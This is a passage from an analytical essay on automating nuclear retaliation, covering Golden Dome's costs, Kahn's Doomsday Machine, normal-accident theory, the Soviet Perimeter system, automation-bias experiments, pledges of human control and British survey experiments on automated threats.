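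The network depends on software for battle management. One program already links American ship-based and land-based defences, and Lieutenant General Collins of the Missile Defense Agency told a House committee that this provides a layered defence against missiles and drones. Golden Dome would need something much faster to control thousands of satellites. AI could help it sort warheads from decoys and assign interceptors. But the Pentagon has guarded the design closely, so outsiders can't tell how much it will rely on AI or whether an officer will have to approve each shot. The boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, so any approval would probably have to cover a whole attack rather than a single missile.

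In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield broadly like the one Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of the money would go on 7,800 interceptors in orbit. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes the reasoning. Interceptors must orbit low to reach a missile in time, but satellites in low orbit can't stay over one place, so nearly all of them would be out of reach when a missile launched. Keeping 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, would therefore take thousands. Drag from the upper atmosphere would also bring each one down after about five years, so the country would have to build some 30,000 over the 20 years.

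The orbital layer would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once, which is about $74 billion per missile. That figure is an average, whereas Nitze's test concerns the cost of countering one more missile. But the number of satellites needed rises with the number of missiles launched together, and no country pays close to $74 billion to add a missile. On these figures, the orbital layer fails the cost test by a wide margin. The ground-based layers might do better. Other estimates are higher. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports one of $3.6 trillion from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

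Guetlein replies that CBO is "not estimating what I'm building". He may well be right, because CBO had to invent a design, and the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has also told lawmakers the orbital interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. This standard is looser than Nitze's, because a country may be able to afford a shield that its rival can still overwhelm for less.

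The programme's first goal is now much more modest than what Trump ordered. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said in September 2026 that a first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing weapons to "deter a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other new technology.

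A shield works far better against a small attack than a large one. If three independent layers each stop 80 per cent of the warheads that reach them, there is about a 92 per cent chance that none of ten warheads gets through. Such a shield could also protect the leaders who would order a reply. That would make retaliation more likely, which is part of what supporters of automatic retaliation want, while leaving the decision to those leaders.

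Progress by late 2026 was mixed. Guetlein announced in August that twelve companies had passed the first ground tests for orbital interceptors, with flight tests to follow in 2027. But The Insider's *SpaceX Excluded from the Competition to Develop a Key Component of Golden Dome*, citing Bloomberg, later reported that the Pentagon had dropped five companies from parts of the competition because of poor results in the first stage. Trump had asked Congress for about $18 billion more for 2027, but the Republican leader in the Senate thought the request was unlikely to pass. The Democrats due to take control of Congress in January had doubts about both the cost and the need.

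Golden Dome's military supporters promise less than Reagan, who hoped that a missile shield would help to abolish the weapons it was built to stop. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, told The War Zone that rivals had already put interceptors in space and that the United States wanted to "rebalance that in terms of deterrence". His spokesperson later said that by interceptors he meant anti-satellite weapons, including a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. Saltzman expected the competition in space to continue.

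## The case against a deterrent that no one can stop

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, described a "Doomsday Machine" that, unlike Golden Dome, seemed to let its owner stop competing. He used it to show what goes wrong when people judge a deterrent only by how well it deters. The machine appears in his book *On Thermonuclear War* and, in nearly the same words, in his essay in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*.

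### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn supposed that for $10 billion the United States could build a device that would destroy the earth. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground, out of reach of enemy bombs, and connect it to a computer with sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would die along with his people. Kahn stressed this because most deterrents threaten populations and may spare the people who make the decisions.

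He wanted a deterrent to have six qualities, and thought the machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five:

| Quality | Kahn's view of the Doomsday Machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Nobody could devise anything more frightening |
| Inexorable | An enemy could hardly destroy it in time, and no leader could lose his nerve |
| Persuasive | Even the most simple-minded could understand it |
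| Cheap | It would probably cost little compared with existing weapons |
| Not accident-prone | An accident was less likely than with existing forces, but still too likely |
| Controllable | It failed |

Kahn gave the fifth score because the machine had very few buttons and engineers could see where trouble might start. Missiles on submarines and in silos, and bombers kept in the air, offered many more chances for a mistake. The low price was a limited advantage. Time magazine reported a claim by the physicist W. H. Clark that smaller nations could afford bombs of nearly this power, so the first owner could not expect to be the only one for long.

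Kahn had worried that some overenthusiastic colonel would hear of such a deterrent and order one. But in two years of briefings, senior officers and civilian officials rejected the idea. It attracted only some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who he thought focused too narrowly on making deterrence work.

### The hope of relaxing forever

A machine that reacts only to nuclear explosions would not deter a rival from invading an ally. Kahn therefore imagined a second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, whose computer would also follow world affairs. The United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviets must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. In the book's version of the passage, reprinted by Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the machine's owners could "relax forever"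 their interest in defense.

The British physicist Patrick Blackett held a milder form of this hope. He suggested that if air power really had abolished global war, the West urgently needed to work out how little effort would keep it abolished. Albert Wohlstetter disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that "Deterrence, however, is not automatic", and expected it to be much harder to achieve in the 1960s than most people believed.

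Kahn gave several reasons to doubt that building a Doomsday Machine would let a country relax. The Soviets would rush to build one too, and each side would race to publish its code of forbidden acts first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. If both machines were switched on under those rules, each would trigger the other. Many people would also see building one as the worst provocation short of an attack, so a rival who discovered the project early might attack before it was finished.

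Even if the Soviets believed in the American machine and gave up their own, Kahn thought trouble was almost certain, because the machine would end the world the first time the two sides read its code of forbidden acts differently. The code would have to define each act exactly enough for a computer to recognise it. If it forbade the Soviets to invade an American ally, for example, Soviet officers might secretly arm rebels there, or soldiers might cross the border for an afternoon and call it a mistake. Kahn thought it impossible to define such minor provocations in a useful and unambiguous way, and possibly larger ones too.

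A shorter code that covered only the clearest cases would be safer, but the owner would need other forces for everything else. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn concludes that the West would need "safe-looking" forces for limited wars.

Kahn also worried that the machine could embolden its owner. A country that nobody dares to attack can bully its neighbours and threaten to destroy two or three cities in any country that interferes. He had in mind a richer China or a country like the Germany of 1933, not the United States or the Soviet Union, which he thought were too satisfied with their positions to take the risk. But a rival cannot be sure that a satisfied country will stay satisfied, so even a machine that worked perfectly could make the rivalry worse.

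### The cost of a failure

Kahn's main objection was that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Nobody could step in once the computer had acted. Putting people in charge of the machine did not satisfy him either, because he thought no Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few people the power to kill everyone.

How good a deterrent is depends on how often it fails and on how many people die when it does. About three billion people were alive in 1960. Kahn thought that the United States and its allies reluctantly accepted the possibility of 100 or 200 million deaths in an all-out war. Taking 150 million as the middle figure, a Doomsday Machine would kill twenty times as many people, so it would have to fail less than a twentieth as often to be an improvement. Suppose that ordinary deterrence has a 1 in 100 chance of failing over some period,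 and the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The average number of deaths would be:

Ordinary deterrence: 0.01 × 150 million = 1.5 million

Doomsday Machine: 0.001 × 3 billion = 3 million

The machine's expected death toll is still twice as high, though it is ten times as reliable, and that excludes the loss of all later generations. The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why Kahn expected governments that faced the choice openly to prefer what he called "lower quality" systems, which deter less well and do less harm when they fail.

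Lowther and McGiffin could fairly say that they proposed nothing like a Doomsday Machine. Their system would fire existing missiles at an enemy, which is closer to a third device of Kahn's, the Homicide Pact Machine. If deterrence failed, that machine would automatically destroy both countries but spare most of the rest of the world. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. The difference may be smaller than he supposed. Daniel Ellsberg, his former colleague at RAND, later argued in a book (excerpted by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW) that the real arsenals already came close to a Doomsday Machine, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world.

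If the missiles are the same with or without the machine, automation lowers the chance of a deliberate attack but adds some chance of a mistaken launch. If either would lead to a full nuclear war, the machine is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds. For example, if the yearly chance of an attack meant to kill the leaders is 1 in 1,000, a machine that adds a yearly chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of a mistaken launch does more harm than good, even if it prevents every such attack. A country with well-hidden submarines already faces a lower risk of attack, so it needs a more reliable machine to reduce its overall risk of war.

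According to John Wohlstetter, Kahn wrote about a similar choice between two systems. The first could not be destroyed but carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, while the second was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people asked to choose preferred the second, so they evidently did not think even a well-protected deterrent was worth a 1 per cent chance of accidental war. They may have been wrong, since the answer depends on how likely the clever attack is.

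### Rules and refusals

The rule about five bombs is simple enough for anyone to check, but it has no exceptions. The computer would destroy the world even if the bombs came from a third country or a Soviet commander acting without orders, or were American bombs that had gone off by accident.

Programmers could add exceptions, such as requiring the machine to identify the attacker before retaliating, or to hold back if a country had launched by mistake. Each exception would make the program harder to predict and give an enemy something to imitate. If the machine did not retaliate for accidental launches, for instance, an attacker would try to make the start of an attack look accidental.

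*Man and Machine in the 1960s* recounts a related warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. He imagined a learning machine, like those that already played games, in charge of a push-button nuclear war. Following its programmed rules, the machine would probably do anything to secure a nominal victory, even if humanity did not survive. Wiener also doubted that an off switch would help much, because people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

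A person can refuse to act because something seems wrong, even if they can't name the rule that the situation breaks. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did this in 1983, when he judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Supporters of automatic retaliation want to remove the possibility of refusal because an enemy might count on it. But if no one can stop the machine, no one can stop a mistaken launch, and mistakes will remain possible unless the machine can reliably tell when retaliation is justified.

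### Accidents in complex systems

Better engineering would reduce the risk of a mistake, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that it cannot remove that risk from systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that neither its designers nor its operators foresee. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is going wrong. A university has only the first property, since there is usually time to correct a mistake, and an assembly line has only the second, since everyone can see where it has jammed. In a system with both, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought them unavoidable, though they might be rare.

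One of his main examples was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow, and much of the reactor's core melted.

Supporters of automation can also cite this story, because the pumps had responded correctly and the people had overruled them. But a reactor's automatic response is fairly safe. Pumping in water does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas nuclear retaliation to a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

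Automatic retaliation is tightly coupled because it is meant to remove the minutes officers would spend telephoning one another and arguing. Its complexity depends on the version. Kahn's trigger is so simple that Perrow's theory hardly applies to it, but it cannot distinguish one kind of explosion from another. The system Lowther and McGiffin propose would distinguish many kinds of attack and match a response to each, but its parts could also interact in many more ways.

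A more optimistic group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people do complex and dangerous work with very few disasters. They credited constant training, backups and a habit of learning from small errors. Operators of an automatic deterrent have much less to learn from, because they can rehearse parts of its operation but hope never to see it used.

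Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. One of his cases is the radar station at Thule in Greenland. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if the station fell silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the ice a few miles away, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The patrol was meant to prevent false alarms, but it could have caused one if the bomber had hit the station, because the Air Force would have lost contact with both at once, as it expected to in an attack.

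Sagan made the argument more general in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He was responding to proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Extra protection can backfire in three ways:

- Adding a part can add a fault that disables the whole system. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, to take an invented figure, a force of 10 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance.
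- People take less care when they think that someone else is checking.
- Owners who feel safer take bigger risks, as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes.

The possibility of failure is an especially serious problem for relying on one trusted machine. The owner is supposed to relax and cut his other forces because the machine is so safe, which leaves him with less to fall back on if it fails.

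A false alarm that somebody caught in time may show that the safeguards work, or that they are fragile. Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase cited in a Hudson Institute paper. Either way, people were among the safeguards, so the lack of an accidental nuclear war so far is weak evidence of how a machine would have done without them.

### The replies to Lowther and McGiffin

Most reactions to Lowther and McGiffin's "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019) were hostile. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019) replied in detail in *Whither Skynet?*, welcoming AI that would help analysts sort intelligence but rejecting its use to command nuclear weapons.

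He first denied that the danger had grown as much as they claimed. Russia's new Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long route, so it would give leaders more time to respond. Submarines had already been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades.

O'Brien's more general objection is that the machine's data would be unreliable. Before a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to flood American sensors with misleading signals. Once fighting starts, even with conventional weapons, it may attack the satellites and communications that supply the data. O'Brien pointed out that in Go, the game Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned, the positions of the pieces are never in doubt. In a war, a satellite might go silent because of a nuclear attack, a conventional attack or a broken part. If the designers program the machine to treat silence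 as a sign of nuclear attack, it may turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. If they program it to ignore silence, an enemy can cut off its data before attacking, and the machine no longer solves the problem it was built for.

O'Brien also quoted a rule from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". The president would be accountable for the responses he had chosen in peacetime, but nobody would have judged whether the attack shown on the screen was one that those responses were meant for.

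In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had misrepresented the article they criticised. He wrote that AI was only one of its four options and that AI's current limits might not last another ten years. He still thought that the new weapons seriously threatened American command and control. He also accused sceptics of expecting perfection from AI when people make mistakes under stress, share their colleagues' errors and have biases.

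He is right that people can decide badly. They can panic and launch at a false alarm, and an enemy can kill them or frighten them out of replying to a real attack. An enemy who counts on preventing a reply may be tempted to attack, though mainly when the country has few weapons and an exposed capital. Kahn observed that a small risk of utter destruction may deter a nation better than a certain but smaller loss. An attacker who faces hundreds of surviving warheads runs at least that risk, however reluctant the president may be to launch them.

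Lowther's own account of nuclear safety also counts against removing people. He argued that the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through "a layered approach to security" that did not rely on perfect individuals, and that any AI would need the same approach. Some of those layers have been officers and officials who could refuse to pass on a warning or an order. Without them, every remaining layer would be a machine, which makes it more likely that several would fail from the same cause.

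## The case for automating parts and keeping the launch decision human

A government can automate most of these layers and still keep a person who can refuse to launch. By most accounts the Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Its engineers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack destroyed Moscow.

Soviet planners had reason to doubt that an order would come from Moscow. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens, and Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party, then had to push a button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" (Burr and Savranskaya, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009). By the early 1980s the leaders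 were old and often ill, and the planners feared that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow within six minutes.

### How Perimeter worked

Writers disagree even about the name. A chapter on Cold War automation in a volume edited by Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, keeps "Perimeter" for the rockets that broadcast the launch order and "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement. Most other accounts use the two names interchangeably. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the description by the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system. Combined with the chapter, it suggests this sequence:

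1. Activation. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on and gave advance permission to launch. In peacetime it stayed off.
2. Detection. Sensors looked for the shock, light, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. Contact. If the sensors registered explosions, the system tested its links to the leadership. While those links worked, the decision stayed with the leaders.
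4. Transfer. If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed straight to the officers on duty in a deep concrete bunker, bypassing several levels of command.
5. Launch. If those officers decided to retaliate, they fired command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, submarines and bombers.

The computers therefore did not choose a response. They established that certain conditions held, and this changed who could give the order.

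The command rockets also removed some people from the launch process. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot that draws on Hoffman's book, reports that in earlier exercises many Soviet officers who received a launch order called headquarters back to confirm it. During one accidental alert, all but one officer either called back or did nothing. Perimeter's rockets sent their orders directly to the missiles, which removed hundreds of opportunities to refuse at the silos and left only the one in the bunker. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the decision to use any that survived an attack might have fallen to three officers.

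### The rejected automatic trigger

Two senior insiders gave an American researcher, John Hines, opposite answers about whether Perimeter needed those officers. The interviews appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet land-based missile force, described a system that would launch every remaining missile once light, radioactivity and pressure had triggered it. He said there was "no need for anyone to push a button".

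Nine months later, Hines and colleagues report, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed such a trigger. His chief and the party secretary responsible for the arms industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then turned it down, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, and it "was never realized". He was following the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the automatic system existed.

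Surikov is probably the more reliable witness, since an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin may have meant only that nobody at the silos had to push a button. He may also have wanted to impress an American who had just asked him about US nuclear strategy. Both records are notes rather than transcripts, so we can't settle the matter from their exact wording.

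The notes give no reason for Akhromeev's refusal. The United States also had command rockets, but according to the chapter in Boulanin, it never built them into a system like Dead Hand because it feared a catastrophic accident. Soviet officials may have had a similar fear.

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped to build Perimeter, saw the officers as a "last layer of sanity". As Beudot recounts, he thought they might decline to fire even during a real attack, because there would be little point once half the world was in ruins. That possibility makes retaliation less certain, but it may not weaken deterrence much. If there were a 90 per cent chance that enough weapons survived to retaliate, and a 50 per cent chance that the officers then fired, the chance of retaliation would still be 45 per cent. That is enough to deter even the attacker in the severe crisis described earlier, who stood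 to gain 40 and lose 100.

Hoffman was less sure that the officers would decide anything. If their superiors had drilled them to follow a short checklist and every item was satisfied, he thought they might just do as they had been trained. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, made the same criticism of American missile crews, whom he regarded as part of an automated system. On this view, Akhromeev's decision kept a human being in the bunker but may not have ensured that anyone would exercise judgement. Nobody can tell which man was right about the officers, because no crew has ever faced the choice.

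### Time to wait

Perimeter's builders thought it would make a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told the magazine Wired that the system was meant to restrain their own side, in a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on warning. He can switch the system on and wait to see whether any missiles land.

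Let q be the chance that a warning is real, W the leader's loss if he waits during a real attack and so cannot reply, and D the loss if he launches at a false alarm. Launching looks better than waiting when

q × W > (1 − q) × D

If W and D are both 100, he launches once he thinks the warning is more likely to be real than false. Suppose Perimeter would deliver the reply nine times out of ten. Waiting would then lose him the reply only one time in ten, so W falls to 10, and he should launch only if he is at least 91 per cent sure. The numbers are invented and leave out the missiles he would lose by waiting, but they show how a reliable reply can protect against false alarms. This benefit did not depend on the Americans knowing about Perimeter, which the Soviet government kept secret.

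The evidence that Soviet commanders used the extra time is poor. Korobushin told Hines that the Soviets based all their calculations on launching before American missiles landed. Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar confirmed it about 14 minutes before. The leaders could spend more than 10 of those minutes deciding, because an order took only 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov said the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because well-informed leaders didn't believe their forces could absorb an attack and retaliate effectively. Perimeter may have calmed a few people in Moscow, but it does not seem to have replaced either plan.

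It has not done so since, either. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Russia would have to consider striking first if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe again. In the same interview, quoted in The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"*, he said that Perimeter was functioning and "has even been improved". If he was right on both points, Russian planners do not think guaranteed retaliation is enough, perhaps because Perimeter can launch only the missiles that survive an attack.

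Yesin's remark is also some of the better evidence that Perimeter still exists. He had held a senior post in the force that would operate it, but had left that post more than twenty years earlier and did not explain the improvements. Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence whether the bunker still has a crew, or whether the improvements include the trigger that Akhromeev rejected.

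### The version with AI

Modern supporters of the middle view want machines to give leaders better information and more time, which would make both automatic retaliation and hasty human launches less tempting. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that he expected AI to be hugely useful for detecting attacks and wanted to reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. He said it was "profoundly wrong" to describe this position as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

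*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several jobs that AI could do. Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing software in 2024 that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or notice that a sensor was behaving oddly and had probably broken. Detecting broken sensors might be the most valuable of these jobs, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

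All these programs help determine whether a missile is in the air. Agahi points out that deciding whether it is a threat takes knowledge of the political and military situation, which the software may lack. A single missile launched during friendly negotiations probably means something different from one launched a week into a war. Stanislav Petrov relied on this kind of reasoning in 1983, when he doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles.

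The chapter in Boulanin compares the arrangement to a dumb-bell. One weight is the warning system, the other is the machinery that carries out an order, and the bar between them is human assessment and decision. Both weights are already highly automated. As AI takes over more of the assessment, the bar gets shorter, and the chapter warns that the weights must never touch. If they do, a fault in the warning system can cause a launch without anyone having a chance to stop it.

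American commanders are already using AI for part of the work. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to interpret vast streams of data. Kimball worries that speed will weaken human oversight of the war plans as well as of the final order. A president who has a few minutes to choose among three options has limited control if software drew up all three and nobody examined them closely.

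The Pentagon as a whole seems to be in less of a hurry. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote in 2024 that AI in nuclear command offered both opportunities and risks, found in a June 2026 article for War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as protecting communications from hackers.

### Automation bias

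The main objection to the middle view is automation bias. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they may act on a false alarm.

A human check loses much of its value if the checker often defers to the machine. Suppose that a warning system wrongly reports an attack in 1 crisis out of 1,000, and that an officer who properly examines the evidence catches nine out of ten of these errors. A false alarm then gets past the officer in 1 crisis out of 10,000. If the officer examines the evidence only half the time and otherwise trusts the machine, the rate rises to 5.5 in 10,000, even though the chain of command is the same.

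Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine in a military task. They showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, the participants judged ten more aircraft, with parts of each picture hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look.

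In most of these rounds, participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The rate was presumably much higher among those whom the advice contradicted, since people have no reason to change an answer that the adviser has just confirmed. When the adviser was an AI program, people's likelihood of changing their answers depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated it at 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge making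 people overconfident.

The curve measures how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them, and changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Some of the evidence on accuracy supports the paper's interpretation. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI used the advice better, and their accuracy rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent. But the differences in reliance are only a few percentage points, and a mistake in an online survey has no consequences. An officer who thought that millions of lives depended on the answer might check more carefully, or might be too frightened to check at all.

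Soldiers may also behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the AI program matched its reliability more closely. The researchers think West Point's training, which includes working with AI, may be the reason, but they say they can't prove it. People who choose a military academy may have differed from their peers before they arrived, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

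Training is nevertheless the most common remedy. A political declaration on the military use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges governments to teach personnel what their systems can and cannot do. In May 2025 a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in its draft text. But training can also make people less likely to question a system. Hoffman worried that drill would make Perimeter's officers follow the checklist, and armed forces value quick obedience in a nuclear crew. Useful training would include exercises in which the computer is wrong and the right response is to say so.

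Better technology may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system succeed 10,000 times has little practice in catching its failures. In nuclear warning, though, every alarm of a full-scale attack has so far been false, which could teach officers to dismiss a real one.

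People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted their machines too much. The automated systems misidentified aircraft, and the crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. Three people died in two incidents. Keeping the launch decision human therefore depends on people knowing when to distrust the machine, and the experiments suggest only that some people can learn to judge this better.

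### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. The American promise in 2022 to keep a "human in the loop" came partly from a recommendation by a national commission on AI the year before. McGuire recalls that when he proposed such a promise in the White House in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks the promise got into the official review of nuclear policy almost because officials had more pressing things to argue about.

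The American promise covers warning as well as launch. It is national policy, so it binds the United States only until a president changes it. The British and French promises are also national policies that their governments can change.

China joined the United States in a narrower statement in November 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met. Both governments published the same sentence, which said that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House official responsible for arms control, counted this as a success because China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy. But he told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement contains no definitions, inspections or penalties.

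Russia, which may still operate Perimeter, has made no comparable pledge. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and nuclear command do not oblige it to make one, because they are only recommendations. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it does not commit either country to any limit on automation.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an automatic mode may differ from a manual one by only a few lines of code or the position of a switch. Vaddi notes that armed forces keep their use of AI secret, so an outsider would first have to find out what they have installed. Korobushin and Surikov contradicted each other about whether a human had to act, although both had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control.

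The pledges also don't define what counts as a human decision. If Perimeter worked as Yarynich described, a human made the final decision, so the Soviet Union could have signed the November 2024 pledge in good faith, even if Hoffman was right that the officers would follow their checklist without thinking. A more useful agreement would have to specify what the person must know, how long they must have to consider it and whether they may refuse. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for this kind of move from a broad political principle to practical safeguards.

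The chapter in Boulanin recommends that, until governments agree on such rules, their armed forces meet regularly so that each understands how the others use automation. The meetings could not prove that a country has no automatic mode, but they might make it less likely that one side mistakes the other's computer fault for a decision to attack.

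## Whether automation makes a threat more believable

If the commitment argument is right, people should take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer will carry it out. There are almost no historical cases to check this against, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024.

### The Estonian crisis

All three experiments used the same imaginary crisis, set in 2030. In it, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia. Estonia and Britain both belong to NATO, the Western alliance whose members promise to defend one another, so Britain has a duty to help. Putin warns that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

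The scenario then continued in one of two ways. In the human version, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the automated version, he announced that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon on their own if the country's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the agencies had confirmed the system was on.

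Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured how believable the threat was. They also said how much they would support crossing the line anyway, which measured whether the threat worked. Separately, they estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

In Study 1, 800 British citizens answered these questions, and about half read each version. Study 2 repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens but left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. A real system might well include an override, and Schwartz and Horowitz thought the original wording might have exaggerated the contrast. Study 3 used Study 2's wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few, each MP read both versions, in random order.

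| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39 per cent in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Up by over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

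In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human version. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. In Study 2, automation again made the threat more believable, but the drop in support for crossing the line was too small to distinguish from chance. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a rise in believability of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, which is probably the Study 2 sample.

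The MPs, by contrast, found the automated threat no more believable but were more inclined to give in to it. The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if automation had no effect.

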